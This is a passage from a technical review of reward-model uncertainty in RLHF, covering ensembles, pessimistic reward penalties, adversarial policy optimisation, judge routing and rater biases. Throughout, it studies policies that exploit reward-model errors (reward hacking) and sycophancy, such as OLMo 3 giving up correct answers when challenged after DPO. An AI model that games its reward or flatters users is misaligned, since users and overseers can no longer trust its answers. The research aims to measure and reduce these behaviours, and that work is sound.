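This adds only a second output number to an ordinary reward model, so it takes almost no extra computation. *RewardUQ* classifies such heads as measuring label uncertainty, and *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of uncertainty in language models, interprets the variance of a reward distribution in the same way. *RewardUQ* itself makes the more common assumption that each output has one fixed reward and that all the randomness comes from the rater's choice.

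The labels on a single pair aren't enough to separate the mean from the variance. A margin of 2 with a standard deviation of 3 predicts the same 72% as a margin of 0.94 with no variance. Comparisons with other outputs can help to tell them apart, but when the margin is exactly zero, the prediction is 50% whatever the variance, so a perfectly balanced near-tie gives the network no information about variance. Developers who want to find near-ties that divide raters would do better to look for margins close to zero than for large variances.

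Sun and colleagues measure an output's uncertainty by how much its distribution overlaps with those of many other outputs. They calculate the overlap with the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 1 for identical distributions and approaches 0 for distant ones. They chose this over using the standard deviation directly because, they argue, an output with a wide distribution can still have a clear rank if its mean is far from those of the other outputs. In their policy-training experiment, the overlap measure worked better than the standard deviation.

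The overlap depends on how unusual a reward is as well as how uncertain it is. If every output's reward has a standard deviation of 1 and most have a mean of 0, an output with a mean of 0 has an overlap of 1 with these, and one with a mean of 4 has an overlap of 0.14. The second looks much more certain only because its mean is higher, which is a problem if the reward model has overrated it. The comparison also covers outputs for different prompts, but the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't determine how rewards should compare across prompts.

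A language model can also estimate label uncertainty without training. Banerjee and colleagues asked several models to imagine a diverse population rating a text's aesthetic value, and to return a score range that was wider if people were likely to disagree. They treated every score in the range as equally likely, so a range from 40 to 70 has a standard deviation of about 8.7. They defined the true reward as the middle of the range, so their tests couldn't show whether the ranges matched real disagreement.

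### Calibration and confident mistakes

A reward model is calibrated if outputs that it gives a 70% chance of winning win about 70% of the time. Hahami and colleagues argue that Bradley-Terry training harms calibration because it turns a 51% preference and a 99% preference into the same label. They recommend using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, and collecting labels that record the rater's confidence.

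The second recommendation probably matters more, because a forced choice discards the rater's confidence before training begins, and no loss function can recover it from a single label. The ordinary logarithmic loss also accepts labels between 0 and 1, such as a recorded tie, so a tie button helps estimate label uncertainty as well as the margin.

*RewardUQ* compared LoRA ensembles, ensembles of small heads, dropout and a Bayesian last layer. It chose the settings on UltraFeedback and tested the models on RewardBench, a benchmark in which every pair has a designated winner. The reward models were built from general language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and from versions with up to 8 billion that other developers had already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. LoRA ensembles and dropout were tested only up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute required.

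Average calibration was reasonable, with the gap between predicted and observed win rates typically below 10 percentage points. The error of the upper and lower bounds was typically below 4 points, but this measure counts only cases where the observed rate falls outside the bounds, so very wide bounds would score perfectly. This error rose sharply for one ensemble of small heads built on a general model with 32 billion parameters.

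To reward useful bounds as well as safe ones, *RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident if the two outputs' reward intervals don't overlap. Its ranking score is

$$\frac{C_T}{T + 0.2F} - \frac{C_F}{F + 0.2T}$$

$T$ and $F$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, and $C_T$ and $C_F$ are the numbers of confident predictions in each group. A model that ranks 100 pairs correctly (40 confidently) and 10 incorrectly (2 confidently) scores 0.33.

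The Bayesian last layer scored highest in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of small heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the choice between these two methods. Both rely on a fixed embedding, and both improved considerably when the underlying network had already been trained on preferences. When it hadn't, LoRA and dropout did better, since they also adjust the network. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. As model size increased, confident correct predictions rose faster than confident mistakes fell.

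The definition of confidence works poorly for near-ties. The intervals overlap for the candle-wax pair because the rewards are known to be equal, and for the Welsh pair because the rewards are very uncertain, but the score counts both as unconfident. RewardBench also has no ties, so a model gets no credit for identifying one.

Sun and colleagues compared PURM with other reward models on the same benchmark, all based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table includes BRME, a reward model with several heads that estimate its confidence. Log loss is the average $-\log$ of the probability a model gives the correct winner, so lower is better. Chat Hard is a category of trick questions and subtly different answers.

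| Reward model | Accuracy, all | Log loss, all | Accuracy, Chat Hard | Log loss, Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 82.9% | 0.49 | 48.8% | 1.04 |
| Average of five Bradley-Terry models | 84.8% | 0.47 | 50.2% | 1.03 |
| BRME | 81.4% | 0.56 | 52.7% | 1.13 |
| PURM | 84.2% | 0.47 | 50.2% | 1.02 |

PURM nearly matched the ensemble with a fifth of the compute. On Chat Hard, though, all four models were right only about half the time, but much more confident than that accuracy justified. For comparison, a model that gave every pair a 50% chance would have a log loss of 0.69. The figures for PURM seem to use only its mean rewards, so including its variance might have reduced the overconfidence. Even so, the results show that a model can perform well on average and still make confident mistakes on pairs that are hard to tell apart.

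### Whether the estimates flag the right pairs

Sun and colleagues tested for label uncertainty by reversing a growing share of the training labels. PURM's average uncertainty rose until half the labels were reversed, then fell as the reversed preference became consistent. The uncertainty from the five-model ensemble and from BRME did not follow this pattern.

The ensemble's result isn't necessarily a failure, because its members can all predict that either output is about equally likely to be preferred. PURM's success is also ambiguous. Reversing half the labels removes their information about which output is better, so the mean rewards should move closer together. This increases the overlap between the reward distributions even if their standard deviations stay the same.

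These results are averages over whole datasets, so they don't show whether PURM identifies the pairs that raters dispute. Developers could test this directly on MultiPref by checking whether the predicted label uncertainty is higher for pairs on which its annotators disagreed.

To test model uncertainty, Sun and colleagues compared ordinary chat with five unfamiliar datasets: two of mathematics, one of legal questions, one in Chinese and one in Japanese. PURM was more uncertain on the unfamiliar data, while the ensemble and BRME gave similar values everywhere. But overlap could again have risen just because the mean rewards were closer together. The ensemble's values may have been similar partly because its members' rewards contain arbitrary constants, which would add the same spread in every domain.

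Zhang, Ton and colleagues tested whether uncertainty rises when a policy starts to exploit its reward model. They treated a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate it. They then trained a policy against the smaller model and recorded its outputs every ten steps. On both dialogue and summarisation, the last-layer uncertainty generally rose as the two models' rewards diverged. On summarisation, the uncertainty from an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models did not rise steadily with the gap, and increasing the ensemble to five models did not fix this.

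This is encouraging evidence that an estimate that takes little compute can detect a policy moving away from familiar outputs. The evidence that it can identify individual mistakes is weaker, because both the uncertainty and the gap tend to grow as training continues. A near-tie between two ordinary answers would be even harder to detect, since both answers are familiar.

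## Training a policy on an uncertain reward

Suppose a reward model gives each output a mean reward $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. Policy training needs a single reward for each output, so developers must decide how $\sigma$ should change that reward, or how far the policy should move when $\sigma$ is large. Most methods are pessimistic, meaning the policy gains less from an output whose reward is uncertain.

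### Subtracting the uncertainty

A lower confidence bound replaces the reward with $\mu - k\sigma$, where a larger $k$ is more cautious. In the earlier example, a rare sign-off and a numbered list both had a bonus of 0.62, but their standard errors were 0.47 and 0.02. If nothing else about the rewards is uncertain and $k = 1$, the sign-off's bonus, which could easily be due to chance, falls to 0.15. The list's bonus reflects a preference that raters share, and it falls only to 0.60. At $\beta = 0.1$, training then multiplies the odds of the sign-off by 4.5 instead of 490, but still multiplies the odds of a list by about 400.

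Subtraction can only lower a reward, however, so pessimism weakens accidental habits of using a rare feature but strengthens accidental habits of avoiding one. If the sign-off had lost 13 of its 20 near-ties, the bound would move its margin from −0.62 to −1.09, and training would divide its odds by about 54,000 instead of 490. Even if it had won exactly ten, its margin would be about −0.45, and training would divide its odds by almost 90.

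Developers with an ensemble can also subtract a multiple of the variance, $\lambda\sigma^2$, from the mean reward. This penalises small disagreements less than a lower confidence bound does, and large ones more. Another option is to use the lowest reward that any member gives, so that one low score is enough to hold the reward down. A plain average is not pessimistic, but it still dilutes one member's mistake.

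Hahami and colleagues show that these ensemble rules are versions of one formula. They imagine an adversary who chooses a new distribution $Q$ for an output's reward to make the average as low as possible. The adversary pays a cost for moving $Q$ away from the estimated distribution $p$:

$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

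The adversary's best choice of $Q$ multiplies the probability of each possible reward by $e^{-r/\beta}$ and rescales, which shifts weight towards low rewards. As $\beta$ grows, $Q$ approaches the estimated distribution and $\tilde r$ approaches its mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $\tilde r$ approaches the lowest reward in the ensemble. If the estimated distribution is normal, the formula gives $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, a variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

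The normal approximation can go badly wrong at small $\beta$. Suppose eight of ten reward models give an output a reward of 1 and the other two give it 0:

| β | Exact formula | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −0.09 |
| 0.02 | 0.03 | −3.6 |

At $\beta = 0.1$ the approximation is already below the lowest of the ten models' scores. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge this excess pessimism but still recommend the approximation as a default, because a handful of reward models is too few to estimate the shape of the distribution and a single low score can dominate the exact formula. For simplicity, they use the policy's KL weight as the adversary's $\beta$, but say the two can differ. Their paper contains no training experiments.

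They also derive a formula with the opposite sign. If a developer averages the policy's exponential weight $e^{r/\beta}$ over the possible rewards, uncertainty raises the effective reward, to $\mu + \sigma^2/2\beta$ when the reward is normally distributed. Probability theory alone therefore doesn't require pessimism, which is a precaution against the policy exploiting errors in the reward.

### Two outputs with the same average reward

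Suppose two answers about candle wax are equally good. One lists the steps, and the other gives the same steps as a short dialogue, a format that is rare in the preference data. The reward model gives both the same mean reward, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for the list and 0.4 for the dialogue. Raters have no preference, so the ideal policy would keep the reference policy's odds between them. The table shows how training at $\beta = 0.1$ changes those odds.

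| Reward used in training | Margin in favour of the list | Odds of the list multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 1 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 0.075 | 2.1 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 0.30 | 20 |
| Lowest of five reward models (average case) | 0.35 | 33 |
| Mean minus variance/2β | 0.75 | 1,800 |

The penalty for uncertainty has created a preference that no rater expressed, and the usual exponential then amplifies it. Best-of-$n$ selection would be even more one-sided, because the list would win with any positive margin.

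When a policy searches through many outputs, the highest estimated reward tends to be too high. Suppose eight outputs are equally good and their estimated rewards have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.4. The highest estimate will be too high by 0.57 on average, compared with 0.14 if the standard deviation is 0.1. Some correction for uncertainty is justified, but it needn't be a subtraction. Shrinking each uncertain reward towards the average for the prompt would also correct overestimates, without changing rewards that are already average.

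A preference for familiar outputs could also make a policy's outputs less varied. The studies described below judge policies by reward, win rate or benchmark score, none of which measures variety, so they don't show whether this happens. A direct test would train policies with and without a penalty to the same KL divergence, then count the different formats and openings each uses.

### What ensembles achieved in 2023

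*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested the ensemble rules on policies with 1.4 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled the training pairs in place of human raters. The researchers trained five much smaller reward models, mostly with 44 million parameters, on the same labels with different random seeds. In one condition they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

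In best-of-$n$ selection with up to 12,500 samples, ensembles raised the final true reward by up to about 30% without label noise and 75% with it, compared with the average for a single reward model. Much of this gain came from using several models, since plain averaging also did well without noise. With noisy labels, the true reward under averaging eventually fell as $n$ increased. The variance penalty and the lowest-score rule both prevented that decline.

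Without a KL penalty, pessimism reduced the decline in true reward during PPO training but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated the decline with no noticeable loss of performance. With a single reward model, this required a weight of 0.2, which made the final policy considerably worse. When the labels were noisy, disagreement between the reward models grew by about 2.5 times while the policy was trained on their average, but by only about 20% with the variance penalty. This suggests that the variance penalty kept the policy away from outputs on which the models' errors differed.

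These results are encouraging for random mistakes. Coste and colleagues don't describe concentrating the reversed labels on near-ties or on responses with any particular feature, so the experiment provides little evidence about raters who favour lists. The true reward also came from a model with fixed preferences, so the experiment could not have detected a habit in the policy that left that model's score unchanged.

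### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference labels and examined the trained policies' outputs. To vary the reward models more, they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each, at sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. An ensemble could combine models that differed in their pretraining or only in their preference training.

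On familiar data the 25 reward models had similar accuracy. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of the same 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time, and policy training widened their disagreements. Models that shared their pretraining tended to overrate the same outputs.

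Ensembles did better than single reward models, and those with varied pretraining did best. Eisenstein and colleagues tried the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus one standard deviation, and found the minimum generally worse than the others. Hahami and colleagues suggest that the minimum discards too much information when an ensemble is small or its members make similar errors.

None of this removed the habits that all the reward models scored highly. Policies trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. In one example, every reward model gave a high score to a long reply that didn't answer the question. When all the reward models share an error, their disagreement is small, so a penalty based on disagreement doesn't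 correct it.

The main limit of this approach for near-ties is that, with enough labels, the ensemble members all learn the list bonus of 0.2 from a 55:45 split. Because they agree, the uncertainty penalty on that bonus is close to zero.

An obvious remedy is to make the ensemble members more diverse. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes a reward model that combines several specialised parts, cites earlier work stressing diverse reward signals. It also cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of small heads. Varied pretraining should help most with biases that come from the underlying language model, as the initial bias toward bold text in *From Lists to Emojis* presumably did. Varied pretraining can't correct the labels, because every member still learns from the same raters.

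Training each member on different raters would help more. If a tenth of raters always choose lists, members trained on different groups would disagree about lists, and the penalty would increase. But if every group has the same slight preference, the members will still agree, so the penalty won't correct for it.

### An adversary that must be consistent

Penalising each output separately allows a different worst case for each one. The same feature can then be treated as overrated in one output and underrated in another, even though a reward model has only one set of weights. Zhang, Ton and colleagues avoid this inconsistency with adversarial policy optimisation (AdvPO), which uses their last-layer estimate of uncertainty. The policy maximises its reward under the least favourable set of last-layer weights in a confidence region around the fitted weights $\hat\theta$, and the same set applies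 to all outputs.

AdvPO also measures the policy's reward relative to a set of acceptable reference responses. Let $g$ be the average embedding of the policy's outputs minus the average embedding of the reference responses. Solving the adversary's problem leaves

$$\max_\pi\; \hat\theta\cdot g \;-\; b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $M$ summarises the embeddings in the preference data and $b$ sets the size of the confidence region. The penalty grows when the policy's average output moves away from the reference responses in a direction that the data cover poorly.

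AdvPO can handle the equal-mean example correctly if the reference responses contain lists and dialogues in the same proportions as the reference policy's outputs. Using more of either then moves $g$ away from zero and increases the penalty without raising the mean reward, so the best policy keeps the original proportions. But if the reference responses are all lists, the penalty pushes the policy towards lists.

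Zhang, Ton and colleagues proved that AdvPO is less pessimistic than penalising each output. They also compared it with several alternatives by training LLaMA-7B policies for dialogue (Anthropic HH) and summarisation (TL;DR). GPT-4 and human labellers judged the outputs.

| AdvPO against | Dialogue: win / tie / loss | Summarisation: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 31% / 49% / 20% | 75% / 7% / 18% |
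| PPO with reference responses | 35.5% / 39.5% / 25% | 55% / 6% / 39% |
| Same uncertainty estimate, penalty on each output | 36% / 39.5% / 24.5% | 67% / 3% / 30% |
| Three-model ensemble, penalty on each output | 43% / 26.5% / 30.5% | 77% / 3% / 20% |
| LoRA ensemble, penalty on each output | 65.5% / 15.5% / 19% | 84% / 0% / 16% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5% / 33% / 30.5% | 74% / 9% / 17% |

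AdvPO beat ordinary PPO by 57 points on summarisation, but by only 16 points when PPO also used the reference responses. Good reference summaries therefore probably account for much of the gain. Judging by the percentages, the test sets had about 200 dialogues and 100 summaries. If so, AdvPO's lead over PPO with reference responses is a little under two standard errors on each task.

AdvPO and the penalty on each output used the same uncertainty estimate, but only AdvPO had reference responses, so the comparison between them is less clear than it looks. The ensemble's reward models had 3 billion parameters each, so that their total size roughly matched AdvPO's single 7-billion-parameter model. The comparison with the ensemble is therefore fair in total model size, but it can't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of a better reward model.

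### A stronger pull where the reward is uncertain

Banerjee and colleagues leave the reward alone and adjust the KL penalty, multiplying its contribution from each output by the variance of that output's reward:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\mu(x,y) - \beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Uncertainty-aware RLHF aims to let the policy move freely where the reward is reliable and hold it near the reference policy elsewhere. It has been proved, for a simplified version of the problem, that taking variance into account never makes a policy more likely to end up worse than the reference.

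With unequal weights, the penalty is no longer a true KL divergence and can fall below zero, so a policy can score higher on the objective by making uncertain outputs rarer. In the equal-mean example, if the reference policy produces the list and the dialogue equally often, the optimal policy produces about 80% lists and 20% dialogues at any $\beta$. This distortion is milder than that from subtracting a standard deviation at $\beta = 0.1$, but the policy still favours lists over equally good dialogues.

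Banerjee and colleagues give the optimal policy as proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\mu/\beta\sigma^2}$. This isn't an exact solution when $\sigma$ varies between outputs. Adding a constant to every reward would also change this policy, though it doesn't change which policy is optimal under the objective. For example, the formula would favour the list if both outputs had a reward of 1, and the dialogue if both had a reward of −1.

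The experiments compared 80 ordinary PPO policies with 80 variance-aware ones for each of seven combinations of language model and reward source. GPT-2 learned from an ensemble of ten reward models, while Qwen2.5-0.5B and Mistral-7B learned from score ranges supplied by larger language models. The average true reward was statistically the same for both methods, but its variance across policies was 2.5 to 9 times lower with the variance-aware method. For GPT-2, the share of policies that did worse than the reference fell from 29% to 5%. The smallest falls were for Qwen2.5-0.5B, from 29% to 24% with scores from either Gemini 1.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. For Mistral-7B with scores from Gemini 1.5 Flash, the share fell from 48% to 41%.

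A risk of 48% means ordinary training had barely improved on the reference policy. The two methods also seem to have used KL penalties of different average strength. In the published algorithm, the ordinary penalty has weight 1 and the variance-aware penalty has weight $\sigma^2$, which is 75 for a score range 30 points wide. Some of the variance-aware method's extra consistency may therefore come from staying closer to the reference policy. Training ordinary policies with the same average KL weight as the variance-aware ones would test this.

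When Banerjee and colleagues narrowed the range of scores from 1–100 to 1–10, the ratio of the two methods' variances fell from 4.5 to 1.8. They attribute this to smaller differences in uncertainty between outputs. A narrower range also lowers $\sigma^2$ itself, so the simpler explanation fits the result too.

### Smaller updates from uncertain rewards

GRPO divides rewards by their spread within a group, which can turn one badly judged output into a large update. In an example from *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, a prompt asks for a brief, practical tip, and the group of four answers has a mean reward of 9. A good answer gets a reward of 8 and a long, repetitive one gets 20. Ordinary GRPO gives the good answer an advantage of −0.15 and the long one an advantage of 1.66.

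The paper's method, UARM, treats the width of each reward's prediction interval as measurement noise with variance $\sigma_{n}^2$. It subtracts the group's average noise variance from the observed variance of the rewards to estimate how much real variation remains, $\sigma_s^2$. The advantage of output $i$ is then

$$\tilde A_i = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{n,i}^2}\cdot\frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_s}$$

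so an output with a very uncertain reward has little influence on the policy.

This formula handles near-ties better. If all outputs in a group are equally noisy, it multiplies each ordinary GRPO advantage by the square root of the share of variance that isn't noise. In the earlier group with rewards between 0.49 and 0.51, noise with a standard deviation above 0.007 would bring the estimated real variation close to zero, and so all the advantages too.

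The long answer is harder to deal with. Suppose the noise in its reward has a standard deviation of 11 and the other three rewards are exact. UARM lowers its advantage from 1.66 to 0.30. But UARM doesn't weight the group mean by reliability, so the mean stays at 9. Because $\sigma_s$ is also smaller than the original spread, the good answer's advantage worsens from −0.15 to −0.27. Applying the same reliability weights to the mean would help fix this.

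When two equally good outputs have rewards above the group's mean, UARM boosts the more certain one more, and when both are below the mean, it pushes that one down more, so it doesn't consistently favour familiar outputs. With $\sigma_s = 1$ and noise of 0.1 and 0.4, the weights are 0.99 and 0.86, so the difference in a single update is small.

The paper's abstract claims less reward hacking and better-aligned policies, but its experiments only test reward prediction. They measure how much of the variation in ratings each model explains on the half of the test outputs where it is most certain. On HelpSteer, UARM explained 54.3%, compared with 52.7% for the best alternative and 39.5% for an ordinary ensemble. On UltraFeedback, the figures were 79.4%, 77.0% and 63.2%. The paper leaves broader tests of policy training to future work.

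### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

The methods so far make the policy cautious when the reward model has high model uncertainty. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) get better information instead. Their reward model compares two outputs directly and estimates the margin between them. When its model uncertainty about a pair exceeds a threshold, they send the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model that is slower but more accurate.

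The method compares pairs because preference labels don't determine the reward of a single output. For a pair below the threshold, it divides the estimated margin by an uncertainty factor of at least 1, so a large uncertainty moves the margin towards zero, whether it is positive or negative. In the equal-mean example, the margin is already zero and remains so however unfamiliar the dialogue is.

Xu and colleagues trained the reward model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,766 preference pairs. They then compared uncertainty-based routing with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge.

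| Test | No judge | Random pairs | Uncertain pairs | Judge for every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench accuracy, about 43% of pairs sent | 87.3% | 89.1% | 91.6% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench accuracy, about 44% sent | 68.0% | 77.1% | 81.9% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, uncertainty-based routing scored within a point of sending every pair to the judge, and took 609 seconds instead of 1,113. It also beat random routing, which controls for the judge's ability, so there is good evidence that the uncertainty estimate finds pairs the reward model gets wrong.

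The gains shrank when the researchers trained policies. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, the starting model won 24.5% of comparisons and a policy trained without the judge won 28.1%. Sending about 18% of pairs to the judge raised this to 29.8% with uncertainty-based routing and 28.5% with random routing. These differences may be partly noise, because sending about 6% of pairs at random gave a win rate of 26.5%, lower than with no judge at all, and there is no obvious reason for a few better labels to make a policy worse.

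The method deliberately ignores label uncertainty. If the reward model has seen many similar pairs and predicts an even split, Xu and colleagues expect the judge to add little, so they don't send it the pair. This saves money on true near-ties, but it also means the judge never checks a well-supported bonus for lists, because the reward model is confident about it.

When a near-tie does reach the judge, the margin depends on whether the judge declares a tie. A tie sets the margin to zero, but if the judge names a winner, the method assigns that output a probability close to 1 of being preferred, however slight the difference. A probability of 99%, for example, corresponds to a margin of 4.6. A judge that nearly always picks a winner would therefore bring back forced choice, with larger margins than a divided group of human raters would have produced.

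## The quirks that remain

Suppose a developer records ties, enters each one as a preference in both directions, and makes the policy cautious where the reward model's predictions are uncertain. Random rater noise would then do little damage, but the trained model would still have quirks. Some predate preference training. Others come from leanings raters share, traits they can't perceive, or situations no pair in the dataset covers.

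### Habits the model already had

At best, a tie label preserves the reference policy's odds between two outputs, so a model that already tended to write lists keeps that tendency, although no rater approved of it. The tendency comes from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often OLMo 3, an open language model whose intermediate versions are public, gave up correct answers when challenged at different stages of its training. They asked the 7-billion-parameter model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a claim that an expert disagreed. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time after DPO.

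So preference training made the model much more likely to give in when challenged, but the model would still have given in 12% of the time if DPO had left this behavior unchanged. The final training stage rewarded the model for solving problems with checkable answers. That reward presumably doesn't depend on how the model treats users who push back, and the rate stayed roughly where it was after DPO.

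### Leanings that raters share

Raters may also break ties in favour of whatever sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They draw on psychological research which found that people like things more after repeated exposure, and that they judge easily processed text to be truer and better. The paper adds the bias to the reward:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

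The middle term measures an output's typicality by its probability under a language model without preference training, and $\alpha$ sets how much raters care about typicality. The noise term $\epsilon(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when raters compare two outputs.

To estimate $\alpha$, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for each response's correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness ratings and tested whether the more typical response got the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another, so raters almost certainly do favour typical responses. But the more typical of two equally correct responses may also be clearer, which is a fair reason to rate it as more helpful, so part of the estimated bias is probably a response to quality.

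Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Among equally good outputs, the last factor is constant, so training raises the reference policy's odds to the power $\gamma$. With no bias, $\gamma$ is 1 and the odds don't change, but when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1, $\gamma$ is 2 and an 80:20 split becomes 94:6. Typicality bias therefore strengthens inherited habits by making the reference policy's most common outputs even more common.

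How much it strengthens them is hard to say. At $\beta = 0.1$, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 would give a $\gamma$ of 6.7 and turn 80:20 into more than 10,000 to 1. But the researchers estimated $\alpha$ from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole output. If raters respond to the average, and each output is 50 tokens long, the same $\alpha$ turns 80:20 into only about 82:18. The HelpSteer test is good evidence of a leaning in the ratings, but the claim that this leaning plays a central part in models' loss of variety depends much more on the formula.

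A tie button does little to correct a bias towards familiar answers, because a rater who finds the familiar answer slightly better will choose it without feeling undecided.

### Reward models that lean further than people

Other biases are stronger in the reward model than in the people it is supposed to imitate. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote 100 answers to exaggerate it, then rewrote the results to remove it, so both versions were machine rewrites that differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided the winner.

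The researchers compared these verdicts with those of four open reward models and three commercial language models used as judges. The models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. Reward models did worst on jargon and vagueness, where they disagreed on more than half the pairs. The language-model judges chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people.

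If people are indifferent between two versions, the majority of three votes is random, and any model will disagree with it about half the time. With 100 pairs per feature, a disagreement rate slightly above 50% doesn't show that people dislike jargon. It is equally consistent with people being indifferent to jargon and the reward model's scores depending on it a good deal. The correlations also support this reading. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and winning was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

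The training data may be part of the explanation. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer used list formatting, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. If a reward model attributed the entire preference for lists to formatting, it would give them a bonus of 0.64, enough to multiply their odds by about 600 at $\beta = 0.1$. In ordinary data, though, the answer with a list may also be more thorough.

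In the controlled pairs, reward models disagreed with people about formatting only about 15% of the time, so people largely share the models' preference for lists. People showed no preference for jargon when the rest of the answer was the same, so the reward models had probably learned to favour it because it appeared in answers that were better for other reasons. Balanced labels on pairs like these could remove the bonus for jargon. Such labels would be hard to obtain for lists, because most raters would pick the list.

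Bharadwaj and colleagues used a more forceful remedy, adding training pairs in which the exaggerated version always lost. The average gap between models' and people's rates of choosing the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, but disagreement on individual pairs fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%. That is about what one would expect if many of the human verdicts were close to random, since no amount of training would let a model predict those.

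### Scores for equally correct answers

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a subset called Ties that directly tests whether reward models give similar scores to equally correct answers. Each of its 102 prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", has several correct answers. A reward model earns credit for scoring every correct answer above every incorrect one. It earns more if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored correct answers.

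The 21 models with the highest overall scores in the June 2025 paper scored from 67.2 to 90.6 out of 100 on Ties. The overall leader, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork, scored 81.2. Larger models seem to score higher on Ties. Malik and colleagues trained two reward models by the same recipe, and the one with 8 billion parameters scored 76.4 while the one with 70 billion scored 88.3.

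A policy could still have strong habits even if its reward model got a perfect score. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 5 points, "green" 3 and "potato" 0. It passes both parts of the test, because the two correct answers differ by 2 points and the lower-scoring one is 3 points above the incorrect answer. But at $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 2 multiplies the odds of "red" over "green" by nearly 500 million. The score compares gaps within one reward model, so doubling all the rewards wouldn't change it, even though the policy's behaviour could change greatly. To predict habits, a benchmark would have to report the margin between correct answers divided by the $\beta$ that developers plan to use.

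Researchers don't always run the subset either. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) lists it among its evaluation categories, but *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves it out because it doesn't fit a set-up with one correct answer per prompt.

### Traits that raters can't see

OLMo 3's sycophancy rose from 12% to 32% because of data in which a careful reader would have found nothing wrong. In about half of the preference pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The developers assumed the larger model's answer was better, so nobody compared the two. The larger model also gives in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the smaller one.

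When Blank and colleagues trained on these pairs alone, the student's rate of giving in rose to 35%. When they swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers won, the rate fell to 0.6%. The prompts and answers were the same in both runs, so this is strong evidence that the direction of the labels caused the difference.

The behaviour hardly appears in the pairs. Only 11 examples in the dataset (0.004%) show a user correcting a fact, and the model doesn't wrongly back down in any of them. A language-model judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When just one of the two answers endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred answer only 10.6% of the time. Anyone auditing these labels would conclude that they discourage sycophancy.

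The mathematics of DPO suggests how the trait gets through. If model $C$ writes every winner and model $R$ every loser, the reward that best fits the labels is $\log\,(p_C(y)/p_R(y))$, where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that the two models give to an output. The optimal policy is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

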